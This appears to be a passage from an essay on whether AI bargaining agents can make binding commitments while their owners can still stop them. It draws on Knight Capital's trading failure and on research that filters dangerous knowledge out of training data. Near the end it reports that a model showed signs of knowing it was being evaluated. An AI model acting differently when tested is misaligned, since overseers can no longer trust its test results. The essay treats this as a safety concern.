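A rival believes a commitment only if the owner can't override it, but safe deployment requires that people can intervene. The US rule that Knight broke requires brokers to have controls that block orders beyond pre-set limits. The SEC added that Knight's staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. A broker that gave up its power to disconnect so that rivals would believe its commitment would lose a safeguard its regulator wanted it to have.

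Commitment requires that the owner can't step in merely because he now prefers a different outcome, and safety requires that someone can step in when something has gone wrong. These aims are compatible in principle, but the two situations can look the same. In the game of Chicken, the owner of a car that can't swerve most wants to take the wheel when the other driver hasn't swerved either. Intervening then would save lives, but if the other driver expects it, he has no reason to give way.

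The conflict is mildest when the commitment is a narrow refusal. Schelling's agent can't pay more than $16,000 for the house, but he can still inspect the roof and walk away. The directors could dismiss him at any time without helping the seller, as long as they couldn't quickly send a replacement with more money. Switching off an agent removes its threat to act but leaves its refusal in place. An owner who wants credibility should therefore check first whether a refusal would achieve the same thing as a threat.

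An expiry date can also help. The commitment only has to last until waiting has become too expensive for the other side, which was 30 days in the earlier version of the house sale. But an expiry date does little against fast failures like Knight's, where even a commitment lasting a single trading day would have been far too long.

The owner could instead give a third party, such as an auditor or an exchange, the power to stop the agent. If the third party gains nothing when the owner gives in, a rival would have less reason to expect it to step in when the agent bargains hard. The third party would need to understand the system and act quickly, which even Knight's own engineers could not do. It would also have to resist pressure. Schelling's seller could pay the holder of the buyer's bet to release the buyer, and in a dangerous standoff both sides might beg the third party to intervene.

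The most practical solution may be a commitment with exceptions written in advance. The agent could stop automatically if its positions passed a limit, a price rose above a ceiling or its data were more than an hour old. Because the owner has no discretion over these exceptions, the commitment still holds in all other cases. The exceptions must be ones that neither the owner nor a rival can trigger at will. If a firm knows that its competitor's software shuts down after a certain loss, it may try to cause that loss.

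Automatic limits also cover only dangers that someone has foreseen. A price ceiling would have kept the book's price from climbing, and a working limit on positions would have stopped Knight's router, but nobody would have thought to include an exception for sunlight on clouds over Montana. Someone still needs a general power to stop the agent when it fails in an unforeseen way.

DiGiovanni suggests keeping an agent's demands separate from a conditional procedure for renegotiating them. If the demands were incompatible, the agents could use the procedure to avoid a fight. But being able to renegotiate can lead them to demand more. Suppose Alice and Bob are bargaining over something worth 10. Bob can demand 5, which Alice will certainly accept, or 8, which she may refuse. If a refusal leaves both with nothing, he should demand 8 only if he thinks she is more than 62.5 per cent likely to accept.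 If renegotiation would give him 4 after a refusal, a chance above 25 per cent is enough. Incompatible demands would do less damage but might happen more often, so whether the procedure helps depends on how bad a fight would be.

### When other people bear the loss

Owners may not choose these safeguards even when they work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that restricting an agent gains its owner 1, and that there is a 1 per cent chance of a loss of 500, nine-tenths of which falls on other people.

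| | Gain | Expected loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 1 | 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Society, including the owner | 1 | 0.01 × 500 = 5 | −4 |

The owner accepts the risk, although society expects to lose five times what he gains. He would accept it if the chance of the bad outcome were below 2 per cent, but society would benefit only if it were below 0.2 per cent. Even 0.2 per cent may be too high, because the owner's gain may come at a rival's expense.

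Now suppose an exception would cut the possible loss from 500 to 50, but would make the commitment less convincing and halve the owner's gain. The owner expects 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 with the exception and 0.5 without it. Society as a whole would break even with the exception and loses 4 without it. The owner still leaves it out, because it would lower his own expected payoff by 0.05.

The owner would not restrict the agent without the exception if he had to pay for more than a fifth of the damage. But an owner can't pay more than he has. If he were liable for the whole 500 but had assets of only 60, he would expect to lose 0.6 and would still go ahead. This is an argument for requiring safeguards in advance, or at least insurance, when the possible damage is much larger than the owner's wealth.

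Knight, by contrast, bore its $460 million loss itself. Its trades contributed to price moves of more than 5 per cent in 75 stocks, including 37 that moved by more than 10 per cent, and other traders got worse prices in some cases and better ones in others. Knight had a strong reason to be careful, yet it didn't have a second technician check the installation. Even owners who would bear the whole loss may therefore underestimate the danger of an agent they can't stop.

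### Ignorance that makes AI safer

Some restrictions reduce danger. An AI model that has never learned how to make a biological weapon is less useful to somebody who wants one. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify and the developer can't recall. Training a finished model to refuse dangerous requests or suppress what it has learned offers little protection, since further training can quickly undo it.

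In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried removing dangerous knowledge from the training text before the model could learn it, using relatively harmless biology facts as a stand-in. Their strictest filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed about 8 per cent of the text. A milder version used a small language model to recheck some of the flagged documents. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on the filtered text.

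These models had little knowledge of the filtered topics but did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated tasks. They also resisted training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about those topics, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't a very large amount of training, but think an attacker could have serious difficulty finding enough good text.

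Later work has made such ignorance harder to reverse. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data and repeatedly adjusted the model during training to make it worse at predicting such text. Bringing a one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one then took more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

Filtering can also remove useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that found 98 per cent of the unwanted text, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents, so removing whole documents discards useful text too. One alternative is to confine the unwanted knowledge to a part of the model that developers can later remove. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*,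 this can work even when developers identify only half of the harmful examples.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and found no consistent benefit. They suspect that a model can learn to be abusive without any precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts come from a few documents.

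A developer can withhold dangerous knowledge from a model and still correct it or switch it off, and the safety benefit doesn't depend on a rival noticing the restriction. A restriction meant to make a commitment credible, by contrast, works by taking a choice away from the owner. A company could use a model without dangerous knowledge for its negotiations and keep the power to stop it.

Less capable delegates can be safer for similar reasons. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI placed its GPT-6.2 Astra model in the "Critical" category for cybersecurity. A weaker negotiating agent may get a worse price, but it is less likely to be able to break into the other side's computers.

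A capable model is hard to keep ignorant, though. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use the missing facts when the prompt included them, as it might if the model had a search tool. An additional safeguard blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with supplied documents. A negotiating agent with internet access could look up much of what its owner had left out.

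A capable agent might also work out things that nobody has told it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), a safety report, found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. A model that knows it is being tested may behave differently in ordinary use, so this makes good test results less reassuring. The finding also suggests that an owner who hides his true limit from a capable agent can't be sure the agent won't infer it from his messages or earlier purchases. Specialised facts about viruses are harder to guess, so filtering is better suited to keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model than to convincing a rival that a negotiating agent doesn't know what its owner would pay.
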